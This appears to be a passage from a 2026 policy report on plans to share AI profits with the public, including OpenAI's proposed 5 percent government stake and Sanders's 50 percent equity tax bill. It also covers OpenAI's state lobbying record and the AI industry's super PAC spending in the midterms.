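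In the opening week, OpenAI held AI training there for high school students, older adults and veterans. OpenAI also lists recent talks in Washington on computing infrastructure, jobs and journalism. Learning to use AI may well help the people who attend, but the training does little to settle how to tax AI or share the profits.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has committed far more money. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba announced an initial $250 million for grants, partnerships and the Foundation's own projects. The program aims to measure AI's economic effects, support workers and communities through disruption, and develop ways of sharing the gains in the long term. They invite the public to describe how AI is affecting their work, and promise the first initiatives "later this year".

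Siddarth and Zaremba come closer to answering Feliz than the April paper does. They want designs that specify who would pay, which institution would be in charge, what could go wrong and what evidence would show success. They are interested in pilots of taxes on capital and unusually high profits, and in tax rates or dividends that adjust automatically when wages lose ground.

The $250 million budget is large enough for serious experiments, but not for a national program. It would cover the payments for six trials the size of OpenResearch's cash trial, which paid out about $40 million over three years. A nonprofit cannot test a compulsory tax without a government. The Foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a tax that lowered the company's value would reduce the Foundation's wealth. Independent evaluators could limit this conflict of interest if they had the right to publish whatever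 they found.

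## Talks about giving the public shares in AI companies, June to December 2026

The Public Wealth Fund got further in Washington than the April paper's other economic ideas. By the summer, President Trump and Senator Sanders both wanted the public to own part of the AI industry, and OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. No agreement had become public by early December.

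### How the idea reached the White House

Altman began promoting a public stake about a year before OpenAI published the paper. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reports that he first suggested it to Trump in early 2025 and raised it again with senior officials in the spring of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) dates the first approach to early 2026, but Semafor, like NOTUS, places the offer in 2025. According to Semafor, Altman imagined a cross between Alaska's fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump accounts, the government-funded investment accounts for children.

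Sanders started the public debate on June 1, 2026, when, according to Thomson Reuters, he told the Senate that he would propose a "one-time, 50-percent tax" on the stock of the largest AI companies. He argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that humanity should benefit from the wealth AI generates because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. OpenAI had made much the same argument in 2025.

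Altman asked to meet Sanders that week, and they talked for nearly an hour. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support 50 percent. He offered to work with Sanders on the general idea. Sanders wanted half because it would give the public power over decisions, and his spokesman said afterwards that Altman had not committed to that.

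On June 4, NOTUS revealed that the administration was holding its own preliminary talks, which centered on companies giving up shares voluntarily, with the returns perhaps going to every household. Trump confirmed his interest on June 5, when he told reporters on Air Force One about a possible "partnership with the American public". He said he had spoken to "all of them", according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. NOTUS had heard that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration, so Trump may have meant talks about AI more generally. He was still pursuing government stakes on June 22, according to Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*.

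The White House never said how large a stake it wanted, and Trump's officials disagreed about what to do with the shares. Fortune (2026), citing Semafor, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a national wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to use the shares to fund Trump accounts.

On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake in the company. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The talks were at an early stage, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) calls them "very preliminary", so the 5 percent was more an opening suggestion than a formal offer.

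### What Sanders's bill would do

Sanders published the text of his bill on June 18. Its summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a tax of 50 percent of a company's equity, due 90 days after the bill becomes law. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in yearly revenue from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company that reached that level later would have 90 days to hand over half its shares.

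Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business within the same 90 days, so that the public would own half of Google's AI work, for example, but none of its search advertising. That deadline looks unrealistic because large companies often take a year or more to split off a division, and Google uses its AI models throughout its search engine.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would choose its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Separate seats would go to people representing labor, privacy and public safety, and to experts in AI safety and in managing large funds. The commission would vote the public's shares to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

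With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders. It could usually pass its own proposals too, because the other half would be split among many investors who rarely all vote the same way. In the version Sanders first announced, the government would also have held as many board seats as everyone else combined, according to The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity*.

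The revenue threshold creates a bad incentive. If a startup with $199 million in AI revenue and a market value of $4 billion earned another $1 million, its owners would lose shares worth $2 billion, so they would do better to turn customers away. The tax would also affect funding, because investors who needed a startup to be worth $1 billion to justify the risk would now need it to be worth $2 billion. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that the bill would probably reach well beyond the industry's leading firms. A higher threshold, or a tax that rose gradually with size, would fix much of this.

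The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if people in the United States continued to run it or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. Customers who bought more than $25 million of AI products or services would have to report the purchase to the tax authorities, which would make it harder for a supplier to hide its revenue.

### How the plans compare

Altman's suggestion and Sanders's bill would both use donated or confiscated shares rather than cash, but the shares would have very different owners. The table also includes the stake the government took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

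| | OpenAI's suggestion | Sanders's bill | Intel deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public stake | 5 percent | 50 percent | 9.9 percent |
| Companies | OpenAI and, Altman hopes, its main American rivals | AI businesses with $200 million or more in yearly revenue | Intel |
| Do companies have a choice? | Yes | No | Yes, under pressure |
| Votes | Undecided | A public commission votes half the shares | No board seats |
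| Who gets the money | Citizens, through a fund or individual accounts | The Treasury, for direct payments and public services | The Treasury |

INDmoney's *OpenAI IPO vs Anthropic IPO* describes OpenAI's proposed stake as passive, with no votes or board seats. The Next Web treats voting rights as an open question, which seems safer given how early the talks were. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26 percent of the company and legally controls it, so the two sides would also have to settle how a government shareholder would fit into that structure.

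The size of the stake matters far more to citizens than the choice between a fund and individual accounts. The next table shows each stake divided among 340 million people, with an assumed yearly payout of 4 percent.

| Stake | Value | Value per person | Payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI at $852 billion (March 2026) | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5 percent of a company worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 | $6 |
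| 5 percent of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (its December target) | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 |
| 5 percent of every company in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,059 | $82 |
| 50 percent of the same companies | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $824 |

The last two rows rely on *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office. It values the public's half of the companies at $7 trillion, which puts their total value at $14 trillion. Sanders promises more than $1,000 a person because he assumes a 5 percent payout, which gives $1,029.

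Sanders's fund would have trouble paying that much. It could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from AI companies' dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). To send the fund 5 percent of its value, or $350 billion, the companies would have to pay another $350 billion to their private shareholders, for a total of $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies are not profitable. If they paid dividends of 1.2 percent, close to the average for large American companies, the fund would receive $84 billion, or $247 a person. Letting the fund sell a small part of its shares each year would help, but the public would gradually lose its half of the votes.

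Sanders's office also claims that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would lose no money of its own, because it would have paid nothing for the shares. But the payments depend on the value of those shares, so citizens would bear part of the loss.

Using Trump accounts would give more money to fewer people. If the government divided $62.5 billion of OpenAI shares equally among the roughly 14.4 million American children born from 2025 through 2028, each would get a one-time amount of about $4,300. That is much more useful than $7 a year, but adults would get nothing.

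### What the Intel stake shows

The government got its Intel shares, at $20.47 each, by converting $8.9 billion in grants that it had promised but not yet paid. The grants came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. By early July 2026, Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent since the deal, according to Axios, although chip stocks in general had also done well.

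Either figure puts the stake at around $40 billion, about as much as the 5 percent of OpenAI under discussion. The Treasury has a gain on paper but has so far paid none of it to citizens. The stake would be worth about $118 per person if divided among all Americans.

Intel is a weaker precedent on the questions that matter most for AI. Intel gave the government shares in return for money it was counting on, whereas OpenAI would be giving shares away. The CHIPS Act gave officials a legal basis for the Intel deal that they would lack for an AI company. The government also doesn't decide whether each new Intel chip is too dangerous to sell.

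Other deals come closer. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the administration 15 percent of their revenue from chips sold in China in direct exchange for export licenses. U.S. Steel gave the White House a "golden share", which carries veto rights, to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. The government can use the share to stop the company from closing plants, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

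The golden share also shows that the government can have a veto without owning half a company. Congress could ask for a similar share or pass a law if it mainly wants to be able to stop dangerous AI projects. It doesn't need voting rights if its main goal is money for citizens. Sanders's bill combines the two goals, which can conflict. If the commission blocked enough profitable layoffs and product launches to cut the value of AI companies by 40 percent, the yearly payment at a 5 percent payout would fall from $1,029 to $618. Voters might accept the smaller payment in exchange for the protection.

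### Would the government go easy on companies it owned?

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told NOTUS that a government with shares might become "less willing to impose, or enforce, safety rules" that reduced the shares' value. This is a practical worry, because in the summer of 2026 the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its strongest models. If a delay lowered the value of a $1 trillion company by 10 percent, the public would lose $5 billion ($15 a person) with a 5 percent stake, or $50 billion ($147 a person) with a 50 percent stake.

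However, the government already has a financial interest in these companies because it takes $21 of every $100 of their taxable profit in corporate tax. The 5 percent stake Altman suggested would give it a claim on 5 percent of the remaining $79, or $3.95, raising its share of profits to about 25 percent. Sanders's 50 percent stake would add $39.50, raising its share to about 60 percent. If the existing 21 percent does not make regulators lenient, four more points probably wouldn't do so by themselves.

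Publicity could make a small stake matter more than these figures suggest. Few people know how much corporate tax a company pays, but anyone can look up its share price, and the White House has already boasted about its profit on Intel. A president who had promised voters a share of OpenAI would find it awkward to explain why a safety rule had lowered its value. NOTUS also mentions the risk of a bailout. Sanders's bill would forbid the fund from rescuing AI companies, but a future Congress could rescue them with other money.

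Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the shares to a fund with no connection to the officials who test AI models. Altman proposed a US-led international forum on AI standards the day before the Financial Times report, and Axios suggests that the forum might let the government invest with less direct control over the rules. The forum would help only if it had real authority and the administration could not overrule it.

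The opposite fear is that ownership would give the government too much control. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that it would speed up "corporate-government fusion". He thought officials could use AI to monitor Americans and enforce political conformity, which he considered a bigger threat than a central bank digital currency. His argument applies mainly to voting shares. A passive 5 percent stake probably wouldn't let anyone change what a chatbot tells people, although the administration might use the relationship to make informal requests.

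Sanders sees public control as the main benefit. He told reporters that his bill would let Americans "say no" to harmful AI developments. But the commission's independence would depend on its members, and a president and Senate from the same party could fill four of the seven seats with loyalists. Sacks and Sanders would probably each trust the commission under some presidents and not others.

A stake in a single company would also give the government a reason to favor that company. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would profit when OpenAI won customers from its rival. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told NOTUS that the government was already picking "preferred companies" to invest in. Altman's plan for equal contributions would remove most of the government's reason to favor one large lab over another. But the government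 would still have a reason to protect the large labs against newcomers and free models, whose success would lower the value of its shares.

### What OpenAI might get in return

Some people were suspicious of the timing, because news of the possible stake came six days after OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The *FT* (2026) reported that OpenAI hoped to "clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in" from the administration. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to gain favor. At the time, 42 state attorneys general were also investigating OpenAI, though a federal stake would not directly protect the company from them.

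Altman proposed public ownership of companies in 2021 and suggested a stake to Trump in early 2025, well before the dispute over GPT-5.6, so he did not invent the idea to get that model released. But he may have pressed it harder once he needed the government's cooperation.

A little political goodwill would be enough for the gift to pay for itself. If OpenAI is worth $852 billion and gives away 5 percent, the other shareholders break even once the company's value rises 5.3 percent, to about $897 billion. Earlier permission to release a strong model, or a general belief that Washington would not let OpenAI fail, might raise it that much. A gift that leaves the other shareholders richer can still benefit the public, but Congress should be careful about what it offers in return.

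Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, called the suggested contribution "tip money" and wanted the government to take half of the companies' equity and distribute it to citizens. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the 5 percent stake is either based on hype or far too little to cover the damage from AI. The claim that it is too little is hard to dispute, since the stake would pay each person only about $5 a year.

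Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, responded to the proposal with "JUST. TAX. THEM." Raising the corporate tax rate from 21 percent to about 25 percent would give the government roughly the same share of AI companies' profits as a 5 percent stake. The tax would apply to every company without negotiation, and Congress has clear authority to pass it. An important advantage of shares is that they are valuable before a company makes any profit. The public would also benefit if investors came to expect much higher profits later, but a fund would have to sell shares to pay people before those profits arrived.

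### Can Congress take half a company?

A voluntary transfer might require an act of Congress, according to the Financial Times, and Axios considers this likely. Even if the Treasury could accept the shares as a gift, the Constitution does not allow it to spend public money without Congress's approval. Sending the returns to citizens would therefore require a new law or an existing program with the authority to do so, and the rules for Trump accounts might need amending to let them hold shares in a single company.

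A compulsory transfer raises harder questions because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. At Sanders's valuation, the compensation would be $7 trillion, which would defeat the purpose of the transfer. His bill tries to avoid this by calling the transfer an excise tax on the activity of running a large AI business. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on corporations as an excise on doing business in corporate form, which helps his case.

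Opponents would reply that a tax of half the shares is a tax on property and therefore a "direct" tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population, except for taxes on income. A state with 3 percent of Americans would have to pay 3 percent of the tax, however few AI shareholders it had, so in practice Congress could not collect it. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on certain undistributed foreign profits but deliberately did not rule on taxes on wealth. Sanders's tax would be far larger than that one and would be paid in shares. The outcome is uncertain, and the companies would have a strong incentive to fight the tax in court for years.

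A smaller yearly levy, like the 2.5 percent Altman proposed in 2021, would face some of the same objections. It would look more like an ordinary tax if companies could pay in cash.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

No other company had publicly agreed to match OpenAI's 5 percent when the Financial Times report appeared, and there is no sign that any did so later. Altman's suggestion, as reported, leaves open whether Google and Meta would each give 5 percent of the whole company or only of its AI business.

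Anthropic has supported related ideas but has not accepted Altman's. It has suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would owe half its stock under Sanders's bill, has called for a "universal high income" through government checks, which does not commit him to giving up any shares.

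OpenAI filed confidentially on June 8 to list its shares, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026) reports that in September investors offered to value the company at $1.2 trillion, while it wanted $1.5 trillion. By December 1, it had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion because of weak demand and still had not completed the round, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The last valuation at which investors are known to have paid is therefore $852 billion, in March.

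The delay gives Altman more time to arrange a transfer before the listing. A gift of new shares would dilute OpenAI's existing investors, such as Microsoft. After a listing, it would also dilute public shareholders, who might sue to stop it. Anthropic already has public shareholders, because it had listed by November 20. OpenAI's filing is still confidential, but the company has to publish a prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Any firm agreement to give 5 percent to the government should appear in the prospectus, since buyers would need to know about the dilution.

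Sanders had no cosponsors when he released his bill, and Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, he will have to introduce it again.

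## OpenAI's lobbying and election spending before and after the paper

Most of OpenAI's economic proposals, including payments from public shares in AI companies, would need an act of Congress. Anton Leicht, the Carnegie scholar who accused OpenAI of "regulatory nihilism", wanted the AI industry to spend its political money on promoting these proposals. Since then, OpenAI has endorsed a state law much like its own safety proposals, but there is little sign that it has lobbied for the economic ones. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that spent $8.2 million against an author of New York's AI safety law.

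### OpenAI's record on AI safety bills

OpenAI's conduct before 2026 fits Leicht's criticism fairly well. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits and incident reports. It told Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

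In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to soften a narrower successor, SB 53. It wanted California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a testing agreement with the US government. OpenAI had signed both, so it could have complied without doing anything new. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which became law that September.

OpenAI's clearest conflict with the April paper came the week it was published. PPC Land, citing a Wired report of April 9, writes that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team testified in favor of Illinois's SB 3444. The bill would have shielded AI companies from liability for mass casualties and required them to publish summaries of their safety tests. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill took a markedly weak approach to liability and was unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have created an incident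 reporting system, as OpenAI's paper had just suggested, and made developers liable for severe harm to children.

OpenAI then dropped its support for SB 3444 after employees complained, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, and in May it endorsed SB 315, the state's audit bill. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). With that much support, the bill might well have passed without OpenAI, but the endorsement committed the company to audits of its own models from 2028.

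OpenAI has also backed several measures to protect children. In January 2026 it merged its proposed California ballot measure on chatbots with one from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). It endorsed the federal Kids Online Safety Act in May. In August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots.

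### Is the preference for federal rules sincere?

OpenAI's main argument for most of its positions is that the United States should have one set of rules for advanced AI. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argues that differing state laws confuse consumers, are hard for regulators to enforce and take up developers' time, especially at small companies. He also thinks states should not have to judge national security risks, because federal experts have access to classified information and closer contact with the laboratories. Until Congress acts, he wants states to pass laws that mirror one another, and he praises California, New York and Illinois for doing so.

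The argument about expertise is good, because a state agency would struggle to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The argument about differing laws is weaker for the rules already in force, since a company that reports an incident to New York can easily send California the same report.

The bigger difficulty is that, without a federal law, a company that prefers federal rules and opposes state ones is in practice asking for no binding rules. The federal scheme that OpenAI wanted in its January 2025 Blueprint was voluntary. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to limit state AI laws before the national policy meant to replace them existed.

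By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's position was more convincing. In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposed replacing state laws on the most serious risks with binding federal rules, and it supported state laws in the meantime. Its support for SB 3444 is still hard to explain as a preference for federal rules, because SB 3444 was a state bill. Niedermeyer argued that state laws can help if they lead toward "harmonization with federal systems", but there was no federal liability shield for the Illinois bill to match. A wish for lighter obligations better explains OpenAI's support for the bill.

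### Leading the Future and its donors

The harshest charges of hypocrisy concern Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give any to candidates. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of federal AI rules that would override stricter state laws.

Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which builds up a large reserve, rewards friendly candidates in both parties and attacks hostile ones. The two groups share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, according to Fortune (2025). Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. A fourth committee, Building the Future, supports candidates who favor data centers. The network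 also includes Build American AI, a nonprofit that campaigns on issues and does not have to name its donors.

The next table separates OpenAI's own spending from spending by its president, its investors and its main rival. The figures for Leading the Future come from campaign filings collected in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* is the source for the Brockmans' other gift and Anthropic's gift, and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) is the source for Amodei's.

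| Who paid | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Super PACs and candidates | Nothing, according to its June 2026 statement |
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | $2.2 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | A super PAC that supports President Trump | $25 million |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors | Leading the Future | $50 million |
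| Anthropic | Public First Action, which wants stronger AI rules | $20 million, announced in February 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First's super PACs | $1 million |
| Anthropic | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | $3.5 million |

Leading the Future's main committee raised $75.1 million, almost all of it from the Brockmans and the two founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network told NOTUS (2026) that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone, but filings list only about $50 million from the large donors in those months. The higher figure may include pledges and gifts to nonprofits.

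The Brockmans had pledged another $25 million for early 2026, but in June Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". He wrote that he felt terrible about how much the super PAC had distracted people at the company, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The month before, he had said that he disagreed with some of the super PAC's spending decisions.

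### How separate is OpenAI from the super PAC?

In February, Lehane told staff that OpenAI would not give to super PACs or political nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. In its June 1 statement, OpenAI said that Brockman's support for Leading the Future was personal and that the company "does not direct the activities" of the group or have "visibility into their operations".

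The filings support the claim about money, since they list no gift from OpenAI to the network's super PACs. The claim of distance is harder to accept because Lehane advised on setting up Leading the Future. OpenAI confirms that he was consulted at the time but says he is no longer involved. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reports that people in the field believe he also chose Vlasto to help lead the group. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. OpenAI's statement is in the present tense, so it may be accurate, but it leaves out how the group began.

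Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company ever gave money to any part of the network. Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, whose gift could have reached the nonprofit through Leading the Future. Outsiders can't check because the nonprofit's donors are secret. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, accuses OpenAI of "outright lies", but this evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI lied.

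The two organizations' positions have also moved together. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future later endorsed New York's RAISE Act. A year earlier, the network had run a $10 million campaign for federal rules that would override state laws. Andreessen Horowitz, the network's largest funder, still opposed state regulation, and another group the firm backs had fought both laws. This suggests that OpenAI has some influence over the network, or that both were reacting to the same public pressure.

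Build American AI warned that the audits in SB 315 could become "politicized or ineffective", according to Gizmodo, while OpenAI presented the audits as a feature of the bill it was endorsing. In its June statement, OpenAI condemned "astroturfing", or faking grassroots support. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

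Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a former computer engineer in the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act. He ran to represent Manhattan's 12th district and promised to pursue similar rules in Congress. The network spent $8.2 million against him before the Democratic primary on June 23. That was 22 percent of its candidate spending for the election cycle and all of its spending against candidates.

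Supporters of AI regulation spent more than twice as much to help Bores. Center for Political Accountability (2026) puts their total at over $19 million, which brings outside spending by the two sides to about $27 million. Public First, the network Anthropic supports, supplied most of the money for Bores. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI, gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that spent about $2.5 million for Bores. He gave another $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival to Leading the Future that other OpenAI employees also said they would fund.

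Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 35 percent to 39, according to City & State (2026). Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so it's hard to call the result a victory for Leading the Future's policies. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubts that it will scare other candidates away from the subject. It's also hard to say that the attack ads decided the four-point race, since Bores's allies spent far more than his opponents. The ads may even have helped him by making him nationally known.

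The campaign was embarrassing for OpenAI because the company had called for audits and incident reports in its paper, while its president helped fund attacks on Bores, who had passed an incident-reporting law. OpenAI could fairly reply that it did not choose the target, but Leading the Future had been running ads against Bores since at least February, long before OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group.

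### Results in November

At first, the strategy seemed to work. Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of three Republicans in the March primaries in Texas and North Carolina, and all three won, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Their districts were strongly Republican, so they were also very likely to win in November. By backing candidates like these, a super PAC can build an impressive record without changing who sits in Congress, although it may earn the winners' gratitude.

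Sledge calculates that by late October, AI groups on both sides had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Critics told him that the groups had underestimated how much voters disliked data centers and feared for their jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election. Nearly half went to Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, and most of the rest went to safe seats.

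Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, writes that both industries' super PACs won every safe race, but most of their money in competitive races went to backing losing candidates.

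That does not prove the money was useless, since super PACs may choose close races where their candidate is already behind. But it weakens the threat that Fairshake's model depends on. If politicians no longer believe an AI super PAC can end their careers, they have less reason to avoid regulating AI. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The Leading the Future network accounted for $37.6 million of that, so its opponents probably spent slightly more. An earlier count in Fortune (2026) also had supporters of regulation ahead in June, by nearly $28 million to $22 million. The AI industry was therefore divided over regulation, and the two sides, each close to one of its leading companies, largely offset each other's spending.

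Anthropic's spending deserves similar scrutiny. The company favors stricter rules, but it also competes with OpenAI, and rules that suit how it works could give it an advantage. It told Public First's nonprofit not to spend the company's gifts on elections, though the gifts may free other donors' money for campaigning. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic gave in its own name, so voters at least know where it stands.

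The AI industry's political groups raised much more than they spent on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to groups on all sides. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. About $17 million of the money its main committee raised was neither spent on candidates nor held in reserve. Staff and overheads would explain some of it, and Leamer says the super PAC also funds Build American AI.

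### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI spends far less on lobbying than its president gave to politics, but its lobbying spending is growing quickly. It spent nearly $3 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent $1 million and Anthropic spent $1.6 million, Axios reported in *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, OpenAI spent $1.2 million and Anthropic $1.97 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

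Lobbying spending rose again from July to September, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million. That was 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. At least 99 AI bills were before Congress at the time.

In the week the April paper came out, Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also hired lobbyists and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. Days before the paper's release, OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show popular in the technology industry, and promised its hosts editorial independence. The hires and the purchase make OpenAI better able to promote its ideas, but they don't show which ideas it will promote.

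### Has OpenAI lobbied for its economic ideas?

US lobbying reports are of little help here because a company has to disclose its total spending and the subjects it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each subject or which outcome it wanted.

OpenAI reported lobbying on AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy in the first quarter of 2026, which ended six days before the paper appeared, according to Revolving Door Project. It did not list taxes, working hours or benefits. The closest match to those subjects was in a report from Akin Gump, an outside firm that OpenAI paid $80,000 to work on AI legislation, data centers, and "AI and workforce development". The full fee for all three subjects equaled 8 percent of OpenAI's lobbying spending that quarter.

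OpenAI's known endorsements since April cover AI safety and children, and its best-documented testimony that spring supported the liability shield in Illinois. There is no public sign that it has endorsed a bill on capital taxes, a shorter working week, wage insurance or portable benefits. Ownership is the main exception, since Altman promoted a public stake in AI companies to Trump's officials and to Sanders.

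OpenAI could defend its inaction on taxes. A Republican Congress that had just cut taxes on investment was unlikely to raise them, and lobbying for a bill with little chance of passing wastes money and goodwill. The company is also waiting for the research it funded on how such policies might work.

Neither reason explains OpenAI's silence on portable benefits, for which senators from both parties already had proposals. OpenAI had almost nothing to lose by supporting one, and a company that cared only about its image would have had good reason to do so. OpenAI most likely stayed silent because it treats these ideas as less urgent than safety rules, which affect when and how it can release its products.

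The Brockmans' donations could help one of OpenAI's economic proposals while making another less likely. Half of Leading the Future's candidate spending supported Republicans, and the couple's other $25 million went to a group backing Trump, who signed the 2025 tax cuts. Most of those politicians would probably oppose higher taxes on capital, but Trump is interested in giving the public shares in AI companies. The donations were personal, and the first $25 million to Leading the Future came seven months before the paper.

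This record shows which policies received money and support, but not whether OpenAI's leaders believe in the others. In 2021, Altman argued for taxing companies in shares, though he had no obvious political reason to do so at the time. Campaign filings also don't include private conversations, and the public learned of his talks about a government stake only because people involved spoke to reporters. Sincere or not, OpenAI had more reason to make its case openly after the midterms. Two days before the vote, VandeHei and Allen (2026) had predicted in *Behind the Curtain* that AI companies would face a harsher Washington, and the super PAC had failed to make it friendlier.
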